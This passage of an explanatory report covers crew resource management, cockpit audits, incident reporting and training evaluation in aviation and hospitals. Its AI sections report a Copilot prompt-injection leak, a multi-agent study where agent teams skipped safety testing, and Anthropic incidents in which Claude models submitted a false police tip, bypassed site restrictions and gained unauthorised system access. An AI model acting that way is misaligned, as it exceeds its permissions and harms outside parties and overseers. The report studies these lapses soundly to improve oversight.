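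A single agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The researchers ran most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and about 5 points or less with the remaining two.

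In the transcripts, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient data, so they less often discovered that it was missing cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Together, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The researchers did not control the behaviours, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

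The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team. A safety lead was one coding agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. A safety document was a statement of the safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing the work. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points. It includes a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender. The safety score for that task was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

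| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably. The lead alone did as well as a single agent on the sepsis task but made no clear difference on the recommender, where diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap. Group chat was unpredictable, closing most of the gap on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview but none with Claude Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions included looking for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either.

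Someone who supervises a team of AI agents should write down what "safe" means before dividing the work, and should give one agent the job of testing the finished product and the authority to fix it. The evidence covers only Claude models and a few tasks, so supervisors should check that this arrangement works with their own agents.

The experiment had no human participants, so it is not evidence about human crews. Still, the agents' failure closely resembled that of the United 173 crew, in which all three men talked about fuel but none made sure the crew acted in time. The agents neglected the shared problem even though they had no captain to fear, which suggests that a team can fail in this way without an authority gradient. It is uncertain whether the same remedy would work for people. A human safety lead might be tired or outranked, and colleagues might check less because somebody else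 has the job. To find out, an airline could put crews through the same simulated emergency. In half of the crews, one pilot would have the job of deciding when the fuel state requires a landing, while everyone in the other half would be told to stay alert.

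## Observing normal work and reporting mistakes

In 1994, Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots applied its new CRM course on ordinary flights. It couldn't learn this from simulator sessions or check flights, because pilots behave well when somebody is grading them. Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas for help, and within three months observers had watched more than 450 scheduled flights from the cockpit's spare seat. The project became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers record threats and errors on normal flights.

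### How an audit works

*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by the method's developers, Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), describes how an airline runs an audit. Management and the pilots' union first sign an agreement that the records will be anonymous and that nobody will face discipline over them. Each side then lists people it would trust as observers, and the airline invites those on both lists. Most observers are the airline's own line pilots. They train for five days, including two of practice observations.

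Any crew can refuse an observer, who then takes another flight without asking why. If many crews refuse, the airline should suspend the audit, since its pilots evidently don't trust it. The observer speaks only if safety requires it and records no names, flight numbers or dates. Writing up one flight can take three or four hours, so each observer observes at most 15 flights.

For every error, the observer codes its type, the crew's response and the result. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* (Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues) gives examples. A first officer entered a wrong waypoint before departure and the crew caught it in their cross-check, so the error was procedural, trapped and inconsequential. Another first officer ran the after-take-off checklist from memory. The captain noticed but said nothing, and the landing gear stayed down. This was a violation that the crew ignored,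 and it led to a second error.

Three to five people from different parts of the airline then review the raw data with an analyst. They might remove an error that an observer recorded for a missed callout if no written procedure requires that callout. This review corrects individual codes, but it doesn't measure how often two observers on the same flight would agree. Finally, the airline chooses what to change in its training or procedures, tells its pilots what it found, and repeats the audit after two or three years.

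Audits can find problems that inspections miss. In one fleet, observers often saw crews leave checklists unfinished or not use them at all. The airline's check flights and the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections had shown no sign of a problem.

### Common violations and costly decisions

*On error management* (Helmreich, 2000), published in the medical journal BMJ, reports that observers had identified failures of compliance, communication, procedures, proficiency and decision making on normal flights. According to the chapter by Helmreich and colleagues, observers at three airlines watched a little over 300 flights in 1997 and 1998 and recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight. An error had consequences if it led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

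| Type of error | Share of all errors | How often this type had consequences | Share of all errors with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| Procedural (a slip or lapse while trying to follow the rules) | 29% | 23% | 46% |
| Communication | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| Proficiency (missing knowledge or flying skill) | 5% | 69% | 24% |
| Decision (an unnecessarily risky choice that no procedure covers) | 6% | 43% | 18% |

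Suppose an airline counts only violations, and a campaign eliminates them all. Its crews would make 54 per cent fewer errors, but only 7 per cent fewer errors with consequences. Halving decision errors instead would reduce total errors by only 3 per cent, but errors with consequences by 9 per cent. An airline that counts only violations could therefore report a great success while most errors with consequences continued, and it would miss the benefit of a course that improved decisions.

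The exact percentages are unreliable. The observers recorded roughly 600 errors, so the 43 per cent for decisions is based on about 15 cases out of 36.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentionally Noncompliant* reports that crews who deliberately broke procedures were two to three times more likely to make other errors or mismanage threats. The finding comes from a later archive of more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. The average number of threats was about the same however many violations a crew committed, so harder flights don't seem to explain the difference. Skipping a checklist may do no harm itself but remove the chance to notice that the landing gear is still down. Or crews who skip checklists may be less careful in general, in which case enforcing the checklist would help less. The archive isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

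Totals can mislead even when they include every type of error. Two of the three airlines had roughly one error with consequences for every six flights, although observers recorded 2.5 errors per flight at one and 0.86 at the other. Only 7 per cent of errors at the first had consequences, compared with 18 per cent at the second. The third airline, with 1.9 errors per flight, had one error with consequences for every two flights. Fleets differ within an airline as well. In *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) found that violations made up 17 per cent of errors in one fleet and 53 per cent in another at the same company. So a hospital could hardly assume that another hospital's figures apply to it.

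### Reporting and just culture

An audit lasts about a month, so airlines also need people to report mistakes the rest of the time. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send it accounts of incidents, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not NASA, can fine pilots or suspend their licences, but it generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still put a violation on record when it waives the penalty.

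Airlines have a similar scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. A team from management, the union and the regulator reviews each report, plans a remedy and tells the person who filed the report. Around 2000, American Airlines was receiving more than 3,500 reports a year through the program.

These schemes depend on a just culture, which protects honest mistakes but not deliberate or reckless conduct. Helmreich and colleagues likewise distinguish errors from violations.

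That line is hard to apply to routine violations. If a whole pharmacy department skips the records on busy days, punishing the one pharmacist who admits it would be unfair and would stop the others from speaking up. Organisations that use LOSA avoid this by promising that nothing the observer sees will lead to discipline. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot disciplined in over 2,200 audited flights. An organisation that wants to learn about violations probably needs that broader promise for its audits, even if its reporting scheme protects only honest error.

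People keep quiet for reasons besides fear. In a survey at two airlines, 68 per cent of pilots at one thought management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19 per cent at the other, so a shortage of reports from the second airline would not be reassuring. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* (Serou, Sahota and colleagues, 2021) reports that hospital staff often fear punishment and are also unsure what to report and how it will be analysed. AHRQ PSNet notes that hospitals adopted non-punitive reporting from aviation while questions remained about whether it made patients safer.

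People also can't report an error they never noticed. *The NOTECHS+* summarises a study by Thomas in which observers on 323 flights at a South-East Asian airline recorded 508 errors, almost half of which the crews missed. So a count of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. If reports double after a training course, crews may be making twice as many errors, noticing more of them, or trusting the scheme more. Reports are much more useful for learning what can go wrong and why.

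### What an AI incident record needs

Investigators of an error involving an AI system need information that its user may never see. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out what to record when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser) causes harm. They borrow the idea of a chain of causes from methods like HFACS and divide the causes into three kinds.

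System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors from how the agent handled the information it had. For example, the hospital system that left apixaban off a patient's list might have done so because an update made it drop paused medicines, which would be a system factor. If the ward's records were unavailable when it wrote the draft, that would be a contextual factor. If it had the note about the pause but treated the pause as permanent, that would be a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only to describe behaviour and don't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

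To tell these causes apart, they want some information in every report and the rest available to investigators on request.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant logs, with private details removed | Every input and output of the model and the software around it, with times |
| System | The exact model and version, its settings, and links to public documentation | Design and training documents, and a log of what changed in each version |
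| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent did with each tool, what came back, and any errors |

If investigators know the exact version of the system, they can group incidents that involve it and try to reproduce them. The logs should include any text in which the model worked through the task, although that text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

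Public information is rarely this detailed. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public accounts left out the details needed to explain why Copilot had complied, so outsiders couldn't judge how thorough the fix was. The main public databases of AI incidents also lack such details because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions.

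Logs may also be deleted before investigators ask for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had arranged for it to store nothing. In the apixaban example, the stroke came three weeks after the patient went home, so a 30-day limit would leave investigators about nine days to ask for the log. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or could be more serious, which would surely include medicine lists.

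Their list describes the agent thoroughly, but it has no entry for whether a person checked the output before acting on it. Anyone who wants to improve the checking needs that information too.

### Auditing people who work with AI

A LOSA-style audit could supply this information. An observer in the pharmacy would note which records the pharmacist opened, what they compared, whether they accepted or changed the draft, and what else was happening, such as an interruption or a long queue. Later, a second pharmacist would check each list against the records without knowing what the first had decided. This second check has to include the accepted drafts, because they contain the missed errors.

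Here are invented results for 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong.

| What the pharmacist did | Draft was right | Draft was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checked it and accepted it | 690 | 8 |
| Accepted it without checking | 250 | 14 |
| Changed it | 10 | 28 |

The software's log would show only that pharmacists accepted 962 drafts and changed 38. A manager who counted skipped checks would find 264 violations, of which 14 let an error through. That count would leave out the eight errors that pharmacists missed despite checking and the ten correct drafts that they changed. The 14 and the eight also need different remedies, since a better way of checking would help only with the errors that pharmacists missed despite checking.

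Such an audit takes a lot of work, since 1,000 drafts take about 33 shifts at 30 drafts a shift. If the system erred in only 0.5 per cent of drafts, the audit would find about five errors, too few to show much about how well people catch them. The hospital could add deliberate errors, as Stein suggests, provided that someone removes any undetected ones before the patient leaves.

Staff may reasonably see all this as surveillance. A pilot can refuse a LOSA observer, but a pharmacist can't turn off a log that records who signed each list and how many seconds it took. If managers judge people by those times, some will leave the records open for a while before signing. Helmreich and colleagues point out that flight recorders capture what an aircraft did but not why, and the log has the same limitation.

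LOSA's safeguards would help here. The hospital could sign an agreement with staff, let an outside body hold the audit data, and publish results only for groups. On a ward with four pharmacists, leaving out names would do little to conceal their identities, so the hospital would have to pool results from several wards. It would also need to keep the audit data separate from the detailed logs that investigators use after a patient is harmed, because those logs have to show who did what. An observer who sees a patient about to leave without a needed blood thinner must speak up, even if that spoils the observation.

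Being watched probably makes people more careful, so an audit may understate how often they skip checks. LOSA observers still saw many violations, which suggests that pilots didn't completely change how they worked when observed.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An observer in the room is of little use when an agent works at a speed or scale that nobody can follow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have. The models submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

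On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip, which had never reached them, marked as spam in the website's records.

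The spam label prevented the harm, but it didn't alert anyone to the error. The police didn't know about the incident, so a scheme that relied on complaints would have missed it. Only a search of the agent's logs could have found it, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had them by the time the police heard. Meanwhile, the same behaviour could have continued on sites with weaker filters. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

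A search of the logs can miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case of similar severity. This offers some reassurance, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots, just as a second human checker may miss the same errors as the first.

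Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts gives almost no information about risk, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A more usable rate comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. But the testers had enabled internet access and turned off the safeguards that limit hacking, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday use.

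To calculate how often an agent's access to real systems leads to an incident, a company would have to count the occasions on which the agent could have acted on one, and record that access as it happens rather than infer it from plans and settings. In all four of the earlier incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A count of risky occasions based on how the tests were supposed to run would have been zero.

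## How the training is delivered and what it changed in aviation

An organisation can use audits and incident reports to learn what its people get wrong. Training is one possible remedy, and airlines and armed forces have given their crews CRM courses for decades. There is good evidence that crews like these courses, and weaker evidence that they learn from them and behave differently afterwards. Reviewers have tried and failed more than once to establish whether the courses prevent accidents.

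### From needs analysis to refresher course

A well-designed course starts with a needs analysis to find out what a particular group of crews does badly. *Real Time Cockpit Resource Management (CRM) Training* (Kaiser, Eberhart and colleagues, 2010) describes training for crews of the MQ-1 Predator, a US Air Force drone that a pilot and a sensor operator fly from the ground. Earlier research had found that human factors contributed to most Predator accidents, often because crews coordinated badly, fixed their attention on one thing, put a minor task ahead of a major one, or chose the wrong course of action.

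The designers added four things to the crews' initial training: a better classroom course, interactive case histories of accidents, a computer game for practising several tasks at once, and a laptop simulator in which the crew trained as a team. Borrowing a course would have been cheaper, but Robert Helmreich's group found that courses borrowed from another airline consistently had less effect than they'd had at the airline that developed them.

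Pilots often write these courses. A presentation from the University of Central Florida recommends pairing them with specialists in learning, because experts can't fully explain their own expertise and don't necessarily understand how people learn.

Most courses begin in a classroom. In the early seminars, pilots examined their own habits in front of colleagues, which an article quoted by Pollitt and colleagues calls "intensive introspection done publicly". A good instructor still runs the session as a discussion. The group might work out what each crew member on United 173 knew at 17:49, then talk about times when they kept quiet themselves.

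Next, the crew flies a complete trip in a simulator. For example, a generator might fail an hour after take-off. The aircraft can fly safely without it, but then the weather at the destination gets worse and a flight attendant reports a sick passenger. The instructor plays the controller and the cabin crew and gives no help. Each problem is easy alone, so the exercise mainly tests whether the pilots share the work, keep track of the fuel and choose an airport in good time. AHRQ notes that the FAA requires US airlines to include realistic simulated flights like this in their CRM training.

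In the debrief, the crew and the instructor review the flight. The UCF presentation stresses that feedback has to be diagnostic, because knowing the result doesn't necessarily help anyone improve. "You landed with too little fuel" only states the result, while "After the second weather report, neither of you worked out the fuel in minutes" gives the pilots something to do differently next time.

Instructors assess a crew using behavioural markers, which are observable actions that count as evidence of a skill. For example, a pilot mentioning the fuel is evidence of situation awareness, which an instructor can't see directly. Markers for the flight above might look like this.

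| Skill | Evidence of good performance | Evidence of poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Workload management | The captain hands over the radio before starting the checklist. | Both pilots study the failed generator and nobody watches the instruments. |
| Situation awareness | A pilot works out, unasked, how many minutes of fuel remain. | A pilot reads out the gauge but not how long the fuel will last. |
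| Assertiveness | The first officer repeats a concern when the captain doesn't answer. | The first officer hints at the problem once and drops it. |
| Decision making | The crew compares two airports before choosing. | The captain takes the first airport anyone mentions. |

Instructors using the markers can still disagree, since one may hear a hint where another hears a clear warning. *Crew Resource Management Evaluation for Pilots* describes assessment as a persistent challenge. Some researchers want to use technology to understand the existing markers better, while others would replace them with a broader assessment based on cognitive science.

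In the 1990s, the FAA introduced the Advanced Qualification Program, a voluntary alternative to conventional pilot training. Conventional training prescribes a number of hours for each skill and treats CRM as a separate subject. Under the program, pilots train until they can show proficiency, and they practise CRM and technical flying together. At the end, the whole crew flies a simulated trip that tests both.

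Crews also take refresher courses. The US Navy requires CRM training every year, and its current instruction, *COMNAVAIRFORINST 1542.7E* (Commander, Naval Air Forces, 2024), covers the crews of both manned and unmanned aircraft.

### Four levels of evaluation

Most evaluators of CRM use a framework that Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1976, with four levels:

- Reactions: whether trainees liked the course and thought it useful.
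- Learning: whether their knowledge or attitudes changed.
- Behaviour: whether they act differently at work or in a realistic simulation.
- Results: whether the organisation gets what it paid for, which in aviation mainly means fewer accidents.

A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. For example, a course might teach pilots to cross-check each other's entries. If 90 per cent of them learn the method, half of those use it on ordinary flights, and it catches a fifth of the errors they would otherwise have missed, then missed errors fall by 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2). The trainees might rate the course as excellent and pass the test easily, but the airline would struggle to notice any difference in its safety record.

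Evaluators have mostly measured what is easy to measure. *Airline Pilots' Perceptions of and Experiences in Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training* reports that most attempts to validate the training had looked only at trainees' reactions and that a small number had also tested learning. Many of these studies relied on very small samples, a single airline, anecdotes or weak designs.

### What the reviews found

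*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended. But the reviewers could not determine whether it had made any organisation safer, partly because many evaluations collected data on only one level of outcome, such as trainees' reactions or their behaviour.

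Salas's team updated the review five years later in *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), with 28 accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees again reacted positively, but results for learning and behaviour were now mixed, both between industries and within them. The effect on safety was still unknown.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) is a meta-analysis combining the numerical results of the 16 evaluations that met its criteria. It analysed reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, but not accidents.

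AHRQ is more optimistic about safety. It thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that CRM improves the margin of safety, provided that crews apply their training consistently. It concedes that each piece of evidence can be disputed, and that an effect on accidents "has yet to be empirically established".

That is a reasonable guess, but it depends mostly on the proviso. Delta asked for its first cockpit audit to find out whether its crews met that condition, and observers at other airlines later saw many skipped checklists. Combining many disputable studies also doesn't produce strong evidence if they share the same fault. Crews in a simulator know they are being watched, so more simulator studies won't show how they behave when unobserved.

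### Drone crews and naval aviators

Two military evaluations tried to cover more of the levels at once. Kaiser and colleagues introduced their four additions one at a time over 18 months, keeping the earlier ones in place. They compared the 27 Predator training classes that received the additions, with 540 students, to classes that had not. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the U.S Navy's crew resource management* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) assessed a programme that every naval aviator already took each year.

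| Level | Predator crews | Naval aviators |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Students liked all four additions, especially the classroom course and the laptop simulator. | In 51,570 answers to one survey question over nine years, aviators seemed to find the training useful. |
| Learning | There were signs of learning from all four, statistically significant for the classroom course and the laptop simulator. | Aviators did well on a knowledge test (172 responses) and had positive attitudes (553 people). |
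| Behaviour | On two training flights, crews did better with the classroom course alone and with all four additions. | The study did not assess behaviour in the aircraft. |
| Results | Inconclusive | There was no good evidence of an effect on the accident rate between 1997 and 2007. |

The Predator trial is the better evidence that training can change what crews do, because it had comparison classes and assessed students in flight. Oddly, Kaiser and colleagues report a benefit for the first and last stages but not for the two in between, when students were still getting the classroom course that had seemed to work. Differences between the classes may explain some of this. Crew Training International, which led the trial, also supplied CRM courses to the Air Force, so an independent replication would be useful.

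The trial also shows how hard it is to reach the fourth level, even for researchers who set out to do so. While they were collecting data, the Air Force changed the syllabus, the students' experience varied and operations got busier, and the evaluation period was also too short.

The Navy's aviators liked CRM training, knew the material and agreed with it, but there was no sign of an effect on accidents. O'Connor and colleagues recommended concentrating the training on behaviour, especially under stress, and using behavioural markers to find out whether aviators used the skills in the cockpit. Without that data, nobody can tell whether crews failed to use what they knew, or used it and had accidents for other reasons.

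Results were less encouraging in an earlier study, *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 1999), which reviewed the most serious naval accidents involving tactical jets and helicopters between 1990 and 1996. Human error played a part in over 75 per cent of them, and 70 per cent of those involved the aircrew. About 56 per cent of the aircrew accidents included at least one CRM failure. Multiplying these percentages shows that poor teamwork contributed to roughly three in ten of all the accidents.

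The percentages were very similar to those before the Navy introduced its first course, then called aircrew coordination training. Wiegmann and Shappell concluded that the programme's initial benefits had not lasted.

The percentages alone don't establish that. Suppose the Navy had 100 aircrew accidents before the training, 56 of them with a CRM failure, and 50 afterwards, 28 of them with one. The share would be 56 per cent both times, although the number of CRM failures had halved. Ruling this out would require the rate per flying hour. Still, a course aimed at teamwork ought to prevent teamwork failures more than other kinds, which should lower the share. Investigators who have taken a CRM course themselves may also notice more CRM failures than their predecessors did, which would raise it.

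The more useful finding may be when the failures happened. A larger share of jet failures occurred in emergencies and other unusual situations, while a larger share of helicopter failures occurred in routine flight. A single course for both communities would probably spend much of its time on the wrong situations for one of them, which is an argument for the needs analysis.

### Why accident records settle so little

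AHRQ calls accidents a poor benchmark because they are so rare. A rough calculation shows how poor. If an organisation has *a* accidents a year before a course and would have *b* a year after it, the number of years of data it needs on each side of the course is about

7.84(*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

If a course halved the accidents in a large air force that had ten relevant accidents a year, the air force would need about five years of data from before the course and five from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the course prevented a fifth of the accidents, it would need about 35 years of data from each period. For the 9 per cent improvement in the cross-checking example, it would need about 185 years from each, assuming that accidents fell in proportion to missed errors. All these figures assume that accidents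 happen independently and nothing else changes.

So the lack of an effect in the Navy's accident rate is evidence against a large benefit, but much weaker evidence against a modest one, which could still be worth far more than the course costs.

Things other than training also change, as they did with the Predator. One study put its accident rate at 32 per 100,000 flying hours for the period up to 2003, and another found that the rate of the most serious accidents had fallen below 10 by 2006. This was before Kaiser and colleagues began their trial in 2008. If the Air Force had introduced a new CRM course in 2004, it could easily have credited the course with the improvement. Kaiser and colleagues compare the trend to that of the F-16 fighter two decades earlier, which also became safer in the years after its introduction. As the Predator became safer, the causes of its accidents shifted from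 equipment failures towards human factors, so crews can account for a growing share of accidents even while flying gets safer.

Airlines adopted CRM as they were also getting more reliable aircraft, better procedures, and systems that warn pilots about terrain and other traffic. A spoken warning near the ground might have saved Eastern 401 whether or not its crew had learned to share the work, so a fall in crashes of that kind can't be credited to training alone.

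Timing also makes the training's effect hard to measure. Airlines tend to start courses after something has gone wrong, as Pan American did after its accidents in the Pacific. A more ordinary period is likely to follow an unusually bad run even if the airline does nothing, so comparing the two will overstate the effect of the training.

The cleanest test of the training would be to compare operators that train their crews with similar operators that don't. Compulsory training has mostly ruled this out, but for fourteen years the United States required only some small operators to train their crews. According to AeroSafety World (2009), commuter operators whose aircraft needed two pilots or had more than ten passenger seats had been required to provide CRM training since 1995. The FAA did not propose extending the requirement to the remaining commuter and on-demand operators until May 2009,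 after long pressure from the NTSB. Comparing these two groups would still be rough, because the exempt operators flew different aircraft, often with a single pilot, and some may have trained their crews anyway.

### The missing figures on violations and decision errors

None of these evaluations shows whether CRM reduces violations or decision errors. The reviews by Salas's team sort results by Kirkpatrick's levels, and the meta-analysis has a single category for behaviour. Better communication and fewer broken rules would both count as improvements in that category, so it gives no separate figure for violations or decision errors.

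The naval accident studies don't fill the gap because both deal with CRM failures, which HFACS treats as a precondition for an unsafe act. A helicopter crew that fails to brief properly might then commit a violation, a decision error, a slip or nothing at all. The Predator trial came closer, since choosing the wrong course of action was one of the four problems behind its design, but its main result is the training's effect on flying as a whole.

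*The Most Important Aviation System* (Allee, 2004), a master's thesis about naval flying, gives a reason to doubt that the Navy's course did much to improve decisions. The course taught seven skills, which aviators remember as SAD CLAM: situational awareness, adaptability, decision making, communication, leadership, assertiveness and mission analysis. Allee thought these programmes were beneficial but lacked a model of how people decide and any rules for applying the skills. The thesis treats the first three skills as steps in one process that each person goes through, and the other four as ways of getting information from other people.

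If Allee is right, a crew could finish the course communicating very well and still make bad decisions. But the thesis tests its method on past accidents, and almost any sensible method looks good when the analyst already knows how the flight ended.

Cockpit audits are much better than accident records for answering this question, because observers code violations and decision errors separately and see many of them. The audits that Helmreich and colleagues describe found about one violation per flight and one decision error every nine flights. By the same formula, an airline could detect a 20% drop in violations by observing about 360 flights before a course and 360 after it, and Delta's first audit alone covered more than 360.

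For decision errors, the comparison would need about 3,200 flights in each group, more than the method's developers had audited at all airlines combined when they described it in 2003. An audit of ordinary size would detect only the effect of a very effective course. If the course halved decision errors, about 430 flights in each group would be enough.

These numbers are optimistic. A crew that skips one checklist often skips another, and clustered errors take more flights to measure. Coders also disagree more about decision errors than about most other categories, as Ergai found, so an airline would want the same observers in both audits, or at least observers with the same training. An airline working to a regulator's deadline could easily forget that it would need to hold the first audit before the course.

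Simulators are another way to deal with the shortage of decision errors. An instructor can give every crew the same difficult choice and include a tempting shortcut to see who takes it. That would produce enough decisions to compare trained crews with untrained ones. It would work less well for violations, since pilots follow rules more carefully when an assessor is watching.

### The "checkbox" criticism

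Some in the industry instead think the results are weak because many crews never receive the training that the early researchers had in mind. Pollitt and colleagues describe their complaint that CRM has become a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled slides in a classroom or an online module that pilots click through alone. They find the online module particularly strange for a course about teamwork. Video conferences are convenient and cheap, but do little to encourage the frank discussion that the seminars depended on.

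Many operators have pilots design the courses. These pilots know the work well but may have no training in psychology or in how people learn. Pollitt and colleagues say that the resulting courses can be anecdotal and raise awareness without building skill. Course developers complain that they lack time and money. A small operator may hire an outside trainer, whom the regulator doesn't directly oversee, and may skip the needs analysis.

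Much of this was already familiar in 2006, when Salas's team raised similar concerns. The newer criticism comes from a narrative review and position paper written by a group that includes airline captains and CRM trainers. They know the courses first-hand, but they did not survey airlines to find out how many run bad ones.

Poor delivery may well explain part of CRM's missing effect on safety. A pilot who has only read about assertiveness on a tablet has not practised contradicting a captain, so there is little reason to expect a change in the cockpit. But if supporters blame delivery for every disappointing result and credit CRM for every good one, no evidence can count against CRM. Comparing a carefully designed course with a checkbox one, using the same measures for both, would test the explanation. The Predator trial did something like this and found that better training helped in flight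 at two of its four stages.

The industry has responded by adopting competency-based and evidence-based training. In competency-based training, instructors assess pilots while they fly on abilities they need whatever goes wrong, such as communication, workload management and decision making, so CRM is no longer a separate lesson. In evidence-based training, an airline chooses scenarios that suit its own kind of flying and keeps updating them with data from cockpit audits, incident reports and earlier training. If its audits show that crews often continue unstable approaches, the next simulator sessions can include one.

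This addresses several of the complaints, because the audit data serve as a continuing needs analysis and practice in realistic scenarios replaces the lecture. The scenarios don't always need an expensive simulator. Pollitt and colleagues cite an argument that simpler simulations, if carefully designed, can be at least as good for practising coordination, which fits the Predator crews' good results with laptops.

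They also cite research, including a study led by one of them, Annemarie Landman, in which pilots who trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with unexpected events than pilots who rehearsed a fixed set. This matters for decision errors because a pilot who knows when the engine will fail in a session practises a procedure without having to decide anything.

Pollitt and colleagues call the new methods a major step forward, but their reply gives no figures for accidents, violations or decision errors before and after an airline adopted them. They also say that airlines have applied the methods unevenly and that the underlying teaching often remains prescriptive. They recommend evaluating CRM by behaviour and long-term outcomes instead of satisfaction. An airline that runs evidence-based training properly already collects much of the data needed for this evaluation, and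 could publish its error rates from before and after the change.

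## What happened when the training moved to hospitals, ships and maintenance

Airliners crash too rarely for accident records to show whether CRM prevents crashes, but surgical deaths are much more common. If 17 in every 1,000 patients die within a month of an operation, researchers can detect an 18 per cent fall with about 26,000 operations from before CRM training and 26,000 from after it. A national hospital system performs that many in less than a year. Hospitals are therefore a better place to test whether the training saves lives and whether it works outside the cockpit.

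### The Veterans Health Administration

In 2006 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, began a national programme to teach CRM to surgical teams. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about safety risks, and to brief before each operation and debrief after it, using a checklist the hospital had adapted to its own work. Trainers then coached each team by telephone every quarter for a year.

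*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not yet received it, using data from 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days fell by 18 per cent at the trained hospitals and 7 per cent at the others. Deaths are hard to misreport, and the people who collected the figures didn't know what the study was testing. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) also found fewer complications, but it used data from the same study, so it is not independent confirmation.

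The training probably caused only part of the 18 per cent fall. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the trained hospitals began with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the untrained ones with 15. Both groups ended at 14. Hospitals that have an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards whatever they do. Neily and colleagues therefore compared hospitals that started with similar death rates, size and complexity. The fall was then about 50 per cent greater with training, whereas without this matching it was about two and a half times as large. If deaths fell by 7 per cent in untrained hospitals, a fall 50 per cent greater would be 10 or 11 per cent, so the training would account for three or four percentage points.

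Matching can't remove every difference between hospitals. Regional directors chose their training slots partly by how ready their hospitals were, and a well-run hospital might have improved anyway. The researchers also measured the change from 2007 to 2008 for 32 of the trained hospitals, but from 2006 to 2007 for all the untrained ones, so anything else that made VHA surgery safer in 2008 would have counted as an effect of the course.

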